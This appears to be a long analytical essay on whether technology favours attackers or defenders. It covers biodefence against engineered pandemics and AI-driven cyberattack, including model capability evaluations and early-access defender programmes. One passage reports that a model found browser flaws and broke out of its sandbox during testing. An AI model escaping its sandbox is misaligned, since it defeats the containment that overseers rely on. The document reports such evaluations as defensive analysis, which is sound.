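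Another assumption is that the number of flaws is finite and no new ones appear. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, examined what happens when it fails. They modelled a defender who tests an AI system in rounds and repairs whatever turns up. If there are N possible attacks, and each one still open has at least a chance ε of discovery in every round, the defender will have closed all of them with probability 1 − δ or better after this many rounds:

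t = ln(N/δ) / ε

With 100 attacks, a 1% chance of discovery and a target of 99% confidence, t is about 920 rounds. Ten times as many attacks would raise t only to about 1,150, but halving the chance of discovery would double it to about 1,840. The attacks that are hardest to find therefore affect t more than the total number of attacks does.

This result requires every repair to work and last, but later training can undo earlier protections in AI systems. It also requires that new attacks eventually stop appearing. If the system keeps accepting longer conversations or gaining new tools, defenders eventually block each attack, but there may always be others that a patient attacker can use.

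A flaw that defenders have found stays exploitable until they patch it. In a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted but patched only 61% of the total, according to the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. At those rates, an attacker who found every flaw could exploit 39 in every 100, compared with 23 if every flaw the AI found had been patched. The longer a flaw stays open, the more attackers may learn to exploit it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this growth and treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. In one of its scenarios, defenders become quick enough at patching, but attackers still get ahead because the defenders don't find flaws fast enough.

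The defender would do better than in the example if both sides used similar automated tools, because they would tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw that both have found is no use to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. They expected it to favour defenders decisively in the long run if the tools ever find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

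### Conflicts in which the defender cannot catch up

The offensive-then-defensive pattern depends mainly on whether the defender can cover every route of attack at some affordable level of spending. In missile defence, the defender probably can't. Suppose that each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship and the defender fires one interceptor at each, one missile gets through on average. If both sides fire 100, ten get through. To keep the average at one, the defender would need two interceptors per missile against 100 missiles, and three per missile, or 3,000 in total, against 1,000.

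The defender could avoid this only by filling the air so densely with interceptors that no path remained open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They are more hopeful about defence against swarms of small drones. Defensive drones could hover, coordinate their movements and destroy several attackers one after another, so they might close off the space around a target.

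Many computer defences can be used against every attack, unlike an interceptor, which can be used only once. If each of three independent checks stops 90% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand gets through all three. Adding a fourth such check would offset a tenfold increase in attempts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) also models speed, because the defender has to detect an intruder before the intruder gets past the remaining defences. In that model, a small gain in the defender's relative speed can offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow an attack by locking accounts or requiring human approval for risky actions. But these calculations assume that the checks fail independently. If all the checks share a weakness, an attacker who finds it can get past every one of them.

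### Does the balance ever change much?

In 2023 Tabarrok argued that the offence-defence balance has been very stable, even when technology changed rapidly. The first of the three long records he used is the rate of war deaths per head from 1400 to 2013. This rate varies a great deal from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, although armies went from horses and swords to tanks and air strikes.

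He also looked at computing and biology. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which he thinks is in line with the growth of the economy and of the internet's share of it. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable change in biological attacks.

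Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers are usually defenders too. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore gives each side both an advantage and a problem. He expects AI to transform society, but thinks that predictions of a huge shift towards attackers need a lot of evidence.

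Deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between offence and defence, because they depend on how many losses a country will accept before it gives up. If that number stays the same, the death rate can remain stable even when new weapons make attacking much easier or harder. Defence had the advantage in the trenches of the First World War, yet the war was one of the deadliest on record.

The cyber record is also hard to interpret, because people put valuable things online only where they can protect them. If defence had been harder, there would have been less online commerce to attack, and losses might have been much the same share of the internet economy. The share of computing budgets spent on security would be a better measure, because it measures what people pay to keep their losses down.

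Encryption is a clear case in which the balance did shift towards the defender, though Tabarrok's measures do not reflect it. In the Second World War, governments assembled teams of brilliant people to read each other's messages, and nobody could be sure which side would succeed. Today anyone can download free software whose encryption even a major government probably can't break, although spies can still trick the user or get into the device. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, dates only from the 1970s, and online shopping depends on it.

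The averages also hide large swings in the death rate, which moves between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year on Tabarrok's logarithmic chart. With today's population, that range would be 82,000 to 8.2 million deaths a year. For catastrophic risk, the size of the largest swing matters more than the average, because a civilisation that collapses during a swing doesn't benefit from a later return to normal. The record is also biased, since only a civilisation that survived could have compiled it. People have had the means to destroy civilisation for only a few generations, so most of the six centuries on the chart tell us little about whether they will do so.

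The sequencing record covers fewer relevant years than it appears to. For most of the period, sequencing cost far more than a terrorist group could afford, so a fall in price would not have changed anyone's behaviour. Reading a genome is also only one of many steps in making a weapon.

Tabarrok's explanation fails for attackers who have nothing to defend. A person who wants to kill everyone doesn't need to survive the attack, and an AI system could survive a pandemic if machines kept its power supply running. His evidence still counts against the prediction that cheaper technology always empowers attackers. It would be more relevant to catastrophic risk if it covered the worst attack possible at each date as well as the attacks that happened.

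### What decides the balance

Neither a general rule nor the historical average settles a new case, so we have to look at how the particular attack and defence work. Pessimists about cyber defence usually argue that an attacker needs only one way in, while the defender must guard everything. This problem is serious when there are many separate entrances and any one of them leads to disaster, but less serious when the defender can make every attacker pass through the same strong barrier. Encryption is such a barrier, because it protects a message whichever cable carries it.

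Technology also favours the defender more when a defence works against attacks that nobody has seen before. An air filter removes infectious particles whether or not anyone has identified the disease, but researchers can't make a specific vaccine until they have identified the pathogen. Understanding an attack better doesn't guarantee a way to stop it. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. Leading laboratories could therefore have better AI than every attacker and still be unable to protect people.

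Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the case for publishing dangerous knowledge depends on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders because they can fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn researchers not to assume that disclosure will help defenders in AI, where a published discovery may have no equivalent of a patch.

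A good defence also has to be widely adopted. If 90% of organisations adopt a perfect defence, the other 10% remain as exposed as before, and attackers can concentrate on them. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) summarises the work of the security scholar Rebecca Slayton, who argues that the balance between cyber attack and defence depends on the cost of building and running capable organisations, which differs between actors. AI could therefore help a large bank with early access to the best tools while a small hospital falls further behind. Attackers can also adopt new tools sooner than defenders because they can tolerate occasional failures. A power company has to be sure that an AI tool won't shut down its network, and it has no standard method for checking this.

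Finally, defenders can prevent some attacks by making them unprofitable or dangerous for the attacker. Majumdar and Chavan model a defender who chooses how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing damage, and an attacker who then decides how hard to search for flaws. In their numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten a break-in without making it any less likely. But an attacker who expects to lose access quickly has less to gain, and may decide that searching isn't worth the effort. Threats of punishment work in a similar way, but they require the defender to find out who was responsible. Neither method would deter the apocalyptic residual, the people who want destruction for its own sake, so defenders have to stop their attacks directly.

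### What current evidence shows about AI

Researchers have not agreed on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the overall balance unclear and often contentious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes the balance in cybersecurity as "critical but dynamic", since attackers and defenders can use the same AI to look for flaws.

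According to the review, by the end of 2025 AI had made cyberattacks faster and larger in scale, but nobody knew how much it had increased their number. A rise in recorded attacks could partly reflect better detection. The review also treats the balance between attack and defence as something people can influence by deciding who gets access to AI models, which research receives funding and what standards tools must meet. This makes forecasting harder, because forecasters would have to predict those decisions as well as the technology.

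The evidence is less encouraging for defenders in biology, where one study cited in the review suggests that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. A single study is weak support for such an important claim, but there is little evidence against it. The review found hardly any concrete evidence of how well most measures to make society more resilient would work against threats from AI.

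## What would defence against engineered pandemics consist of?

Biosecurity researchers often describe biology as a field that favours the attacker. One of them, Richard Moulange (2025), in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, lists four advantages for attackers, which he takes from a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute:

- Speed: because a pathogen copies itself, it can spread faster than people can make and distribute vaccines or drugs.
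- Cost: a single vial of a dangerous agent is far cheaper than billions of doses of vaccine.
- Choice: an attacker needs only one of the more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect humans, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Repetition: an attacker who fails can try again, but defenders cannot afford to miss even one pandemic agent.

Defenders have one advantage on this list, which is that they have more money and better facilities and can mostly work in the open.

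Attackers may also escape punishment. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, points out that investigators may take a long time to work out who released a pathogen, and that other states may dispute their conclusion.

However, most of these advantages apply mainly against vaccines and drugs. Air filters work even against unidentified pathogens, and people can install them years before an outbreak. The attacker's cost advantage is also less decisive if attackers are few and poor, because a rich society may then be able to spend a million dollars for every dollar an attacker spends.

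### How many people could attempt an attack?

The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a pandemic single-handedly. His prediction depends on somebody publicly identifying a virus that could cause one, which he thought nobody had yet done. Hardly any of those people would want to start a pandemic. He worries most about "zealots", who want mass death for its own sake and resemble Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist in charge of its biological weapons programme in the early 1990s. Its release of anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 injured nobody because the group made several technical mistakes, according to *Bioweapon.AI* (2026), an online overview of biological weapons and AI.

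AI might help people like this avoid such mistakes, or let people with no training attempt an attack. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the second possibility in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus, with no instruction beyond safety training and a session on using AI.

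Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further on nearly all the intermediate steps. An analysis of all the tasks pooled together, which the researchers added afterwards, estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including the AI models.

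The result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but those models are now well over a year old. It is also weak evidence about people who already have some expertise. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Moulange argued that AI helps this middle group most, because novices fail even with advice and the best-equipped programmes don't need it. He cited a virology troubleshooting test on which an AI model from early 2025 scored about 45%, while human virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities. Such scores are limited evidence of practical help, since in the Hong trial good answers on a test did not lead to finished laboratory work.

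### Delay: keeping the means out of reach

Esvelt wants to delay attackers until societies can reliably detect a new pathogen and defend themselves against it. The cheapest way to delay them is not to publish the information they lack. Some researchers look for animal viruses that could cause a pandemic, hoping to prevent them from reaching humans. Esvelt estimates that there are over a hundred times as many such viruses as there are severe natural pandemics in a typical century. Any one of them therefore has less than a 1% chance of causing a natural pandemic in that time, or roughly 0.01% a year. If publishing a virus's identity creates a 1% chance each year that somebody will release it, publication would kill about a hundred people for every person it might save.

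The 1% is a guess based on a few historical mass murderers. Even if it were fifty times too high, publication would still do more harm than good, because the break-even point is 0.01%. He therefore proposes a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, to ban the small set of experiments that would identify such viruses. He thinks research on vaccines and treatments could continue without those experiments.

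The other way to delay attackers is to control materials. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialised companies, many of which check the customer and the sequence before shipping. Members of the main industry group for screening supplied about 80% of the world market in 2022. Esvelt estimated that secure screening by every supplier would cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Screening by 80% of the market achieves much less than 80% of that benefit, because a customer refused by one company can go to another.

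Cost and secrecy have discouraged some suppliers from screening orders, because staff have to examine false alarms and customers don't want to reveal their designs. SecureDNA, which Esvelt helped to found, offers free automated screening to deal with both problems. Its software encrypts each order before checking it, so the screeners never see the design. The database is also encrypted, so it can include dangers that scientists have reported privately instead of publishing a warning that attackers could read.

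Screening remains largely voluntary in the United States. As of July 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that American suppliers had no general legal duty to check customers or sequences, although federally funded researchers must use suppliers that follow federal standards. A revised federal framework was due to tighten these rules, but an executive order paused it in May 2025, and *Bioweapon.AI* records no replacement. The Belfer report recommends compulsory checks for all suppliers and for buyers of machines that make DNA in their own laboratories. It also recommends software that predicts what a sequence does, because existing systems mostly compare orders with lists of known dangers and can miss new ones.

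### Detect: finding a pathogen nobody is looking for

Doctors usually notice an outbreak when enough patients arrive with unusual symptoms. This would be too late for a pathogen that spreads for months or years before it makes anyone ill, as HIV did. Esvelt proposes instead that laboratories regularly sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and other travel hubs, and use software to look for fragments that become exponentially more common. A growing pandemic must produce this pattern even if nobody has seen the pathogen before.

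In 2022 he estimated that a system covering all 328 official ports of entry to the United States would cost less than $1 billion a year. A basic global network at major air hubs might cost only tens of millions. Both figures are projections. The federal government spent about $500 million on wastewater monitoring between 2021 and 2024 and reached roughly 47% of the population, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. Unlike the proposed systems, this one mainly tests for particular known pathogens. Sequencing everything costs much more per sample, and extending coverage to small towns costs more per person.

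During the Covid pandemic, wastewater revealed rising infections four to seven days before clinical cases rose. If infections double every three days, acting four days earlier means facing about 40% as many, and acting seven days earlier about 20% as many. But that lead came from tests designed for a virus that scientists had already identified. Untargeted sequencing is less sensitive, so a new pathogen would have to be more common before anyone noticed it.

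Early detection also achieves little unless officials act on it. The United States and South Korea both detected their first Covid case on 20 January 2020. South Korea's emergency rules let private laboratories start testing, and by mid-February the country was running about 20,000 tests a day. American regulators at first authorised only the test made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which gave invalid results because of contamination during manufacturing. Sherwood-Randall and her co-authors point out that American laboratories had the same technology, and blame the rules for the delay.

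### Defend: blocking infection

Defence is the part of Esvelt's three-part plan meant to stop a pandemic that has already begun. He wants to prevent infection, since a vaccine or drug may arrive late or never. The priority is to protect the people who keep a society running. In the United States, just over 10% of the population works in food, water, energy, policing, health care and critical manufacturing. If they stayed at home during a very lethal pandemic, many other people could die from the collapse of these services.

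Esvelt recommends improving the powered respirator, which uses a battery-driven pump to supply filtered air to a mask. He estimates that somebody sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus. A good respirator in perfect condition would reduce this to between one and six, and germicidal lights inside the device could inactivate the rest. Workers would also need to be able to wear the respirator comfortably all day and remove it without touching a contaminated surface. No product met all these requirements in 2022.

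He put the cost of equipping a seventh of the population at less than $300 per person. If he meant per worker equipped, the total for the United States would be under $15 billion. Actual preparations fall far short of this. In March 2020 the US national stockpile held about 1% of the respirators that medical workers would need in a full pandemic. *Bioweapon.AI* cites a reported shortfall of about $588 million in the stockpile's 2026 funding. The overview also quotes a researcher who favours reusable rubber respirators, which keep for years in storage and protect better than disposable masks.

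Cleaner indoor air protects people without their having to do anything or even know there is a threat, much as clean water protects them from cholera. Protective equipment helps only if people know to wear it. If a building has a suitable ventilation system, better filters can be very cheap. *Bioweapon.AI* cites an estimate that upgrading a 5,000-square-foot office to MERV-13 filters costs about $1.50 a month. These filters catch at least 85% of particles between 1 and 3 microns across and at least half of the smaller ones. These percentages apply only to air that passes through the filter, so the effect on infections also depends on how often the air in a room circulates and how close together people stand.

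Older buildings are more expensive. Replacing a school's ventilation system can cost $500,000 to $5 million, and American auditors estimated in 2020 that about 36,000 schools needed work on their systems. If all of them needed full replacements, the total would be $18 billion to $180 billion. Portable filters and open windows can provide some of the same benefit for less.

Far-ultraviolet lamps kill germs in the air without forcing the air through a filter. Their light, at wavelengths between about 200 and 230 nanometres, damages viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates the outer layer of human skin and eyes. A 2024 study from Columbia University found that it inactivated more than 99% of an airborne virus in an occupied workplace, but the researchers did not measure infections among the people working there. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested whether the lamps reduce transmission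 in human populations. In 2026, *Bioweapon.AI* still describes the real-world evidence as limited to a few settings, with open questions about long-term exposure and the ozone that some lamps produce.

The protection lamps give also depends on distance. Esvelt estimates that lamps operating at one American guideline limit for exposure would eliminate over 99% of airborne pathogens in five minutes, but only about 5% of those in droplets that pass between two people in a second. Ceiling lamps may therefore protect people across the room much better than two people in conversation. He hopes that future lamps could brighten briefly when somebody speaks or coughs, if further studies show that this is safe.

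He also expects employers to pay for the lamps, because common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year. This was optimistic at 2022 prices, when the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for 100 square metres, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker if ten people share the space. To pay for themselves, they would have to prevent at least half of the losses from common infections, even though people also catch infections at home and on the way to work. Cheaper light sources could change this calculation, but the light-emitting diodes he favours needed to become at least fifty times more efficient.

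### How partial defences combine

None of these measures has to be perfect, because an outbreak shrinks once each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Suppose that an airborne pathogen starts with six new infections per case, and that better filtration halves its spread to 3.0. If 60% of people then wear masks that are 80% effective, transmission falls by another 48% (0.6 × 0.8), to 1.56. Germicidal light halves it again:

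6 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) × 0.5 = 0.78

These values are illustrative, but they show how much the last step can matter. With a reproduction number of 1.56, a thousand cases would lead to about 85,000 new cases in the tenth round of transmission, compared with about 83 at 0.78.

The calculation assumes that the measures work independently, but filters and lamps partly duplicate each other, because the filter would have caught some of the particles that the light inactivates. Suppose particles disappear from a room at a certain rate, and the filter and the lamp each add the same amount again. Either one alone halves the concentration. Together they triple the rate of removal, so the concentration falls to a third, not a quarter. With the same masks, each case then causes 1.04 new ones (6 × 1/3 × 0.52), and the outbreak slowly grows.

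Coverage is an even bigger problem. If a third of transmission happens in homes without any of these measures, each case still causes 2.0 new cases there. Protected places add 0.52, for a total of 2.52. On the original assumptions, the outbreak shrinks only if less than about 4% of transmission escapes all three measures. Controlling a pathogen this contagious would therefore also require stronger protection in shared buildings, some protection in homes, or rapid testing and isolation.

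Filters, masks and lamps also do little against pathogens that spread through sex, blood or food. The lamps can disinfect exposed surfaces, but healthcare workers need full protective clothing against diseases that spread through bodily fluids, such as Ebola. If a pathogen spread slowly and without noticeable symptoms, people would not know that they needed protection. Untargeted sequencing matters most in that case, and detecting the pathogen might still leave time to develop a vaccine.

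### Can vaccines arrive in time?

Covid vaccines arrived much faster than any earlier vaccine. Scientists designed a candidate within two days of the virus's genetic sequence being published, and a human trial began 66 days after publication. Even so, the first emergency authorisation took 326 days, and manufacturing and distribution took many more months. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 and G20 have endorsed, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within about 100 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, estimates that meeting this target for Covid could have saved more than eight million lives.

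Esvelt thinks even 100 days is too slow for the worst threats. The Omicron variant of Covid infected about a quarter of Americans within 100 days after it was first sequenced in South Africa, and an attacker could release a pathogen in several airports at once. He adds that a capable attacker might design a pathogen to resist known vaccines and drugs, and that researchers still have no effective vaccine against HIV after decades of work.

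These objections are weaker if other measures slow the pathogen down. Suppose each round of transmission in the earlier example lasts five days. With no defences, 100 cases would in theory lead to a billion new infections in a single round after 45 days. If defences cut transmission to 1.56 new infections per case, there would be about 730,000 new infections in the round after 100 days, so a vaccine ready by then could still protect nearly everyone. Imperfect filters and masks could therefore save many lives even where they don't stop an outbreak on their own.

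The remaining obstacles are mostly practical. According to studies cited in *Bioweapon.AI*, shortages of factories, raw materials and trained staff caused much of the delay in producing Covid vaccines. Governments could keep factories ready between outbreaks and develop prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses. In 2021 the American government proposed a $65.3 billion programme of this kind, but most of it never received funding. In August 2025 the government cancelled about $500 million of contracts for mRNA vaccines, the type that was ready first in the Covid pandemic. Officials argued that the risks of these vaccines outweigh their benefits against respiratory viruses, but vaccine scientists dispute this.

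### Are broad defences enough?

Esvelt believes measures like these could make a civilisation "virtually immune" to the catastrophic misuse of biology. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues have a more modest aim, which they call deterrence by resilience. If a country can detect an attack quickly, limit the damage and recover, an attacker has less to gain and may not attack. They doubt that restrictions alone will work, because biologists also use the dangerous tools for medicine and industry.

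Like other forms of deterrence, this works better against hostile states than against zealots. Esvelt thinks zealots will stop only if they believe every available method would fail. Resilience can still save lives if they attack anyway.

Researchers also disagree about which technologies count as defence. The Belfer report centres on the claim that "innovation infrastructure is security infrastructure" and recommends heavy investment in American biotechnology and AI. Moulange argues that general progress isn't enough, because AI protein design, for example, can help people develop both vaccines and more harmful pathogens. A tool that helps with both equally still favours the attacker, because a pathogen spreads by itself and a vaccine does not. He prefers tools that have no use in an attack, such as forensic methods for working out whether a pathogen was engineered and which laboratory it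 came from.

The two positions overlap. The Belfer report also calls for controls on dangerous AI tools and biological data, and Moulange strongly favours giving defenders better AI. In his interview with Wiblin, he said that restricting access is useful but insufficient, and that he expected the safeguards built into AI models to weaken over time. He therefore wants several layers of protection, with the most effort going into defensive technology.

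Moulange also complains that researchers often stop once they have published a tool. Vaccine developers may not need it, may not know about it, or may spend a month getting it to work. He wants researchers to consult users early and to measure whether the tool makes them faster or more effective. Researchers have run randomised trials of how much AI helps novices in the laboratory, and he suggests similar trials with experts who work on biological defence.

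### Mirror life

Mirror life is a hypothetical danger that could defeat many of these defences. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same set of forms. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite set throughout. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond poorly to a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it.

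A filter would probably still catch mirror bacteria, because it traps particles by their size and motion. But the bacteria might also grow in soil and water or infect animals and crops, so cleaning indoor air would protect only part of what people need to survive. Shulman, whose estimate of laboratory costs Nielsen used, guesses that some rich countries could protect their societies from a pathogen that required the strictest laboratory containment if they had years of warning. He thinks they would have to mobilise on the scale of the Second World War and spend most of their economic output. Growing food would add greatly to the cost, because secure greenhouses need thousands of square feet to feed each person. He doubts that governments would spend this much on a speculative threat.

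Restraint looks more promising for mirror bacteria than for most biological threats. Esvelt advises scientists who find a danger with no feasible countermeasure to keep it private and pursue safer research. Few groups could make mirror bacteria, which is also one of the conditions under which bans have tended to hold. In the interview, Wiblin described creating them as some of the most difficult science imaginable, and suggested that only a state weapons programme would be close enough to success for AI to make a difference. A ban would become harder to enforce if AI and automated laboratories made the work feasible for a small team.

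## Can defenders keep ahead of AI-enabled cyberattack?

Cybersecurity is where people are already trying to put defence ahead of attack on a large scale. By 2026 AI models had become so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI began giving selected defenders access to their models before everyone else. The companies hope that defenders will repair important software before attackers have equally capable AI.

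### What defenders have in their favour

A company that writes its own software can read the source code, while outsiders often have only the finished program. The company can also fix a flaw for all its users at once. In October 2026 a researcher showed that eMudhra, which issues certificates vouching for the identity of websites, had generated eight secret keys so badly that anyone could work them out. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Google blocked the affected certificates in its Chrome browser within two hours of the report, and Mozilla did so in Firefox in under three. Hackaday expects software other than browsers to remain a problem for much longer.

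Defenders can also rule out some flaws in advance. In formal verification, programmers write a precise statement of what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it. No attacker can then find a flaw that makes the program violate that statement, however good their AI is. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Proofs have taken too much work for most larger programs, though AI may reduce that work. They also cover only what the statement mentions, and they assume that the hardware works as described.

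A less demanding option is to write programs in memory-safe languages, which stop a program from reading or changing memory it shouldn't. Anthropic (2026) has a public dashboard of flaws found by its models, and classes about two-thirds of the catalogued ones as memory errors of this general kind. The share may be lower elsewhere, because the dashboard covers many older programs. Still, the figure suggests that rewriting old code in these languages could remove many flaws without anyone having to find them first.

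Sandboxing limits the damage from the flaws that remain by confining each program, so an attacker who takes over the program still has to break out. If AI raises an attacker's chance of getting through each of two independent layers from 1% to 50%, the chance of getting through both rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4. This is a concern because, in tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and broke out of its sandbox.

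### What slows them down

Many devices stay in use long after their makers stop supporting them, and some industrial devices run for 20 years. Makers have little reason to continue support unless the law makes them liable. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that in November 2026 SonicWall urged customers to replace one generation of its firewalls immediately. Even where an update exists, a hospital or factory has to test it first, because a faulty update can stop work just as an attack can.

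AI has greatly increased the number of updates to test. Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, including over 1,400 in October, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Most of the flaws they fix may never matter in practice. Hackaday notes that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued worldwide in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organisations can fix those first, but a flaw is listed only after somebody has noticed an attack, which is too late for the first victims. One suspected espionage group used a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix existed.

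Small organisations have the least capacity to keep up, and some of them maintain software that many others depend on. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites a study of widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

### How capable are the AI models?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". Each model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

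In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. Each version had only ten attempts, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that one before, so this result is stronger evidence of progress. OpenAI later reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol completed "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 attempts.

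These networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and the models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The results therefore show that AI can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access, but not whether it could defeat a well-defended one.

AISI also estimates how quickly this ability is growing, by tracking the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. In a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one.

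Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether this is a one-off jump or a faster trend, partly because its tests have become too easy. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

In September Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's rules, a model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the designation on the company's own tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI had a commercial reason to advertise Astra's abilities, but the designation also obliged it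 to add safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release.

### Giving defenders the tools first

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The launch partners for this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits (Quartz, 2026). In June it added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

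OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, began in May and is open to more applicants. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two levels it has had since August. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer restrictions on defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for authorised testing. In an OpenAI test, the specialised model carried out 95% of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol on the Blue level carried out 2%. Applicants must prove their identity and accept monitoring and legal conditions.

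Daybreak also reaches organisations that could not run such tools themselves. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare can use the models on their customers' behalf without giving the customers direct access. OpenAI has made separate access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and institutions of the European Union. This cooperation is limited to one company and governments that were already friendly with one another.

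The case for starting with a few defenders is that their repairs protect many other people. When Apple fixes a flaw, its customers benefit without access to the AI that found it. But a list of 200 organisations leaves out nearly everyone who has to install the repairs or runs unusual software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The arrangement also lets two private companies decide who gets protection first, which fits poorly with Buterin's wish to decentralise defence.

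### How many flaws have they repaired?

Within about a month, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Organisations that control their own code could fix flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Companies used another Anthropic tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

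Progress was much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic searched other people's code and reported the flaws to them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for 22 May, which can be compared with those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
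| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. The figures for the two dates aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The list may undercount patches, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it also includes patches that maintainers have released and many users may not have installed.

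The flaws in the table are also a small part of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged by November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic says that checking is now the main bottleneck, and that some maintainers have asked it to slow down. In May it put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That figure may be too low, because it can include only flaws already patched, and at the time maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 serious ones reported to them.

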